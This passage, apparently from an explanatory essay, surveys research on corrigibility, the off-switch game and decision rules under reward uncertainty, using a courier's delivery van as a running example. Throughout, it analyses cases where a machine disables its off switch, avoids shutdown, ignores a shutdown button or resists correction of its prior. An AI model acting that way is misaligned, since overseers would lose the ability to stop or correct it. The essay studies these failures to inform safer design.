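This depends on the courier's judgment. If the courier gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is less than 4 once e exceeds a third. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

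| Chance that the sale is bad | Value of selling at once | Value of waiting for a courier who never errs | Error rate above which the machine won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row matches a result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), that a machine dealing with a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Sometimes a machine is right not to wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

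They also study a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(overruled).

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value rises, and P(overruled) is the chance that the person goes against the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions depend strongly on the plan's value. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

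Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty about the reward than the evidence warrants is easier to stop but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more options. Designers therefore can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible.

The incentive to wait is also easy to lose. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that it can disappear if the game repeats or if giving feedback burdens the person. When the chance of a bad sale is 0.1 percent, waiting gains only 0.02, so the machine won't wait if the interruption is a loss of 0.05 to the courier. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a machine with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. For instance, the machine may have seen an unusually good offer for the van that it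 can't show to the courier, who would refuse an ordinary one. Letting the two communicate in a limited way can even make the machine defer less.

### A machine that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about the reward only by waiting for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the courier's old messages show whether the courier is attached to the van, and the courier gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 7.4, less than the 8 the machine gets by disabling the switch, reading the messages and then choosing.

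Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI bases a general objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, on this possibility. He argues that a machine gains from deferring to people only while they can still tell it something. Once it has learned all it can, it will pursue whatever reward it has arrived at, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now. That would be fine if the reward were right, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine has learned the wrong one.

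*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell on this point. In the post's example, a machine is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure of the color. It asks people for their favorite color, after which it has no further use for them and makes the paperclips.

Russell argued that a machine could become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers had given every other reward a probability of zero. Otherwise it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if the designers had excluded the true reward but included one that was 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which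 can happen long before it is certain. He expects the average of the remaining rewards to be far from human values for any learning rule people can now write down.

Russell's figure of 99.9 percent assumes that the difference between the rewards is measured by what people would lose. But a reward can predict behavior almost as well as the true one and still lead to a large loss, as the courier's hidden −90 for the ditch shows. Yudkowsky's objection, however, doesn't show that the average will be bad, because that depends on the rewards the machine started with and on what people can tell it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes a more modest version of the objection, that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

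### Wrong priors and mistaken orders

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a machine's incentive to defer while leaving it uncertain. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That machine is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates a higher value for the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the person says about θ changes its choice.

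In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the result is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine also assigns a higher expected value to ignoring it.

If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If this reward is large, even a working machine shuts down. If it only matches the reward the machine would have received after reaching the button, the machine avoids the button whenever doing so brings even the smallest gain.

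Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that people can verify and that the machine has no incentive to remove, rather than on a correct prior and a correct list of possible rewards. Later proposals also separate deference from reward learning. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference and keeping the off switch usable strictly above the task, and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs goals that give a machine no reason to avoid proper updates. If these methods work, people can stop a machine that has learned the wrong reward, but the machine still needs some way to choose its actions until they do.

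A machine that is unsure of the reward could just obey orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much reward this loses when people make mistakes. In the paper's model, a person orders an action at each step, and the machine decides whether to obey. A machine that picks the best action by its average estimate of the reward does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person never errs. It can do better because it weighs the latest order against all the earlier ones. In simulations, this machine obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

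This result holds only if the machine's model is correct. When the machine lacked features that mattered to the person, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. A delivery drone with no feature for noise would treat an order not to fly at night as a mistake. Extra features made the machine more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines too many features rather than too few, although this leaves more of the reward undetermined at first.

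They also suggest a test in which the machine obeys a number of orders and checks, for each one, whether any reward it can represent would make that order the best choice. If it often finds no such reward, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. Carey objects that a machine can pass such a test and still be wrong. For example, a machine that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one will treat its predictions of the person as perfect and then always take the worse action.

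### Odds that no evidence can change

Russell's argument relies on uncertainty that people can reduce. Armstrong considers uncertainty that they can't reduce in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Someone could propose that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but that doesn't matter, because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict exactly the same behavior, but a machine may act on one of them, and the consequences can be very different from those of acting on the other.

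By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rewards after seeing the data D are

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both rewards, each paired with its own account of the person's errors, give the data the same probability, the first factor on the right is 1, and the odds stay where the designer set them, however much data the machine collects. A weaker form of this problem arises when an observation favors the true goal only slightly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the person's action is also optimal under another goal, the machine's belief in the true goal stays below certainty after it sees that action, even if the person almost never errs.

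Watching the procrastinating courier never changes the odds between two accounts of the courier's behaviour. Either planning is worth 3 and the courier undervalues it in the evening, or it is worth −3 and the courier underestimates the effort at noon. Suppose a machine can lock the television each evening until the courier has planned the next day. If it gives the first account a probability of 0.6, the lock is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so the machine uses it. If it gives that account a probability of 0.4, the lock is worth −0.6, and the machine doesn't. Two machines that started with these probabilities would still disagree however long they watched the courier.

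Asking permission doesn't help here. Suppose the courier always agrees to the lock at noon and always refuses it in the evening, as both accounts predict. The courier's answer gives no information about which account is true, so uncertainty gives the machine no incentive to defer. In the evening, waiting for permission is worth 0 and installing the lock is worth 0.6, so the first machine has a reason to install it without asking.

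The machine also has a reason to protect its prior. According to a comment on Armstrong's post, an agent will give up something of value to stop others from changing its beliefs about theories with identical predictions if its goals depend on which theory is true. If engineers wanted to correct the prior from 0.6 to 0.4, the machine would calculate, using its current beliefs, that the change would leave the courier worse off by 0.6. Designers could avoid this particular conflict by giving more weight to what the courier says at noon, but they would have to do so before the machine started to resist.

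### Four rules for one decision

When nobody can tell which reward is right, a machine needs a rule for choosing actions that takes every candidate into account. For example, the courier's mild and harsh rewards both fit the same driving record. Besides the courier's usual options, the machine can rent tire chains or drive through the mud at speed. Speeding saves time worth 3 but puts the van in the ditch on one trip in five.

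| Option | Mild reward | Harsh reward | Worst value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut as usual | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shortcut with chains | 8 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Shortcut at speed | 11 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Main road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Each of the four common rules leads to different behavior:

- *Averaging* weights the rewards by their probabilities. If the harsh reward has a probability of 5 percent, speeding is best, with an average of 10.5. Above 15 percent, the chains are best.
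- *Planning for the worst case* picks the option with the highest guaranteed value, which is the shortcut as usual.
- *Minimizing the greatest regret* picks the chains. The machine would lose at most 3 compared with the best choice.
- *Staying close to known behavior* keeps to what the courier did. An exact copy, with the courier's mistakes, earns about 7.5 a trip. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the machine takes the usual shortcut on 98 percent of trips and earns 8.9. It never rents chains, since the courier never did.

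Averaging gives the best results if the probabilities are right, but by Armstrong's argument, evidence may never correct them if they are wrong. Neutral probabilities are also hard to choose. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, a common choice, can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data.

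Their alternative gives equal weight to all the policies that a demonstrator might show. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the average reward for each action is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most common action. The courier's shortcut gets 0, the main road −1 and staying parked −2. A machine that maximizes this average mostly repeats what the demonstrator did. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every arrow key in a grid, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The machine still tried to repeat the demonstrated key presses in the same squares. This would be a poor way to help someone who cared about reaching a place rather than pressing keys.

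As in inverse reward design, the worst-case rule depends on an arbitrary zero point. Potential shaping can add 20 to the value of every trip through the mud or by the main road under the harsh reward, without changing what the courier does. All these trips then score lower under the mild reward, so the rule picks speeding, which is worth 11 under that reward. The same change doesn't affect regret or the ranking by averages. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the search for the worst reward can also waste time moving among rewards that differ only by shaping, and proposes removing these duplicates from the set before planning.

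Minimizing the maximum regret avoids the zero-point problem, but the designer must still limit the set of rewards. If a delivery is worth d, the rewards that fit the courier's record make chains worth d − 2 and speeding worth 21 − d. When d can be anything from 10 to 20, the rule selects chains. When the range is 0 to 20, it selects the usual shortcut, because chains could now be worth 23 less than speeding. With no limit on d, every option has unlimited regret. Lazzati and Metelli prove this in general for feasible reward sets, which are unbounded.

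In large environments, a machine may not be able to compute the set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate it efficiently when there are very many states, even if the environment has a simple linear structure.

### How the rules perform

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training for a high average score with training to minimize regret, using mazes where a simulated mouse looks for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so running to the corner works almost as well as looking for it. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand and the best possible score is 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training for a high average score may never correct this behavior.

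A method that minimizes the greatest regret trains on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short, which are the ones with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's greatest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best possible in any mix of the mazes. In their experiments, regret-based methods more often produced a mouse that looked for the cheese, though they sometimes failed too.

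Training the mouse to improve its worst score, instead of to reduce its greatest regret, can fail if some mazes have no route to the cheese. Every policy scores badly in those mazes, so training on them teaches the mouse nothing about the others.

These experiments support minimizing regret, but they don't remove the ambiguity that concerns Armstrong. The reward is reliable whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training can reveal which goal is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to later work the case where the true goal is unclear even in those mazes.

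*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tests the worst-case rule when the candidate rewards are those that correlate with an imperfect reward written by the designer. Across several environments, machines trained for the worst of these candidates had better worst-case results and were more stable than machines trained with ORPO, a method that keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

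For language models, developers often use an ensemble of reward models as the candidate rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious rules: taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Taking the lowest score protects against overrating an answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, but not when all the models share the error, as they did about lists in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a general rule by giving each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score, but the distribution also has to reflect shared errors.

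*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much caution makes good answers look bad, so training excludes them, and that a KL penalty can also exclude good answers unnecessarily.

A cautious machine with the wrong fallback does nothing useful. Suppose that in winter the city closes the main road and allows only vans with chains on the shortcut. The machine can rent chains and make the delivery, which is worth d − 2, where d is the value of a delivery, or stay parked, which is worth 0. If one candidate reward makes a delivery worth nothing, the worst-case rule keeps the van parked all winter. This avoids a possible loss of 2 a trip but gives up deliveries that could be worth 18 each. A machine that stays close to the courier's behavior also stays parked, because the courier sometimes did that and never used chains. A machine that minimizes its greatest possible regret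 sends the van out, because it counts missed deliveries as a loss.
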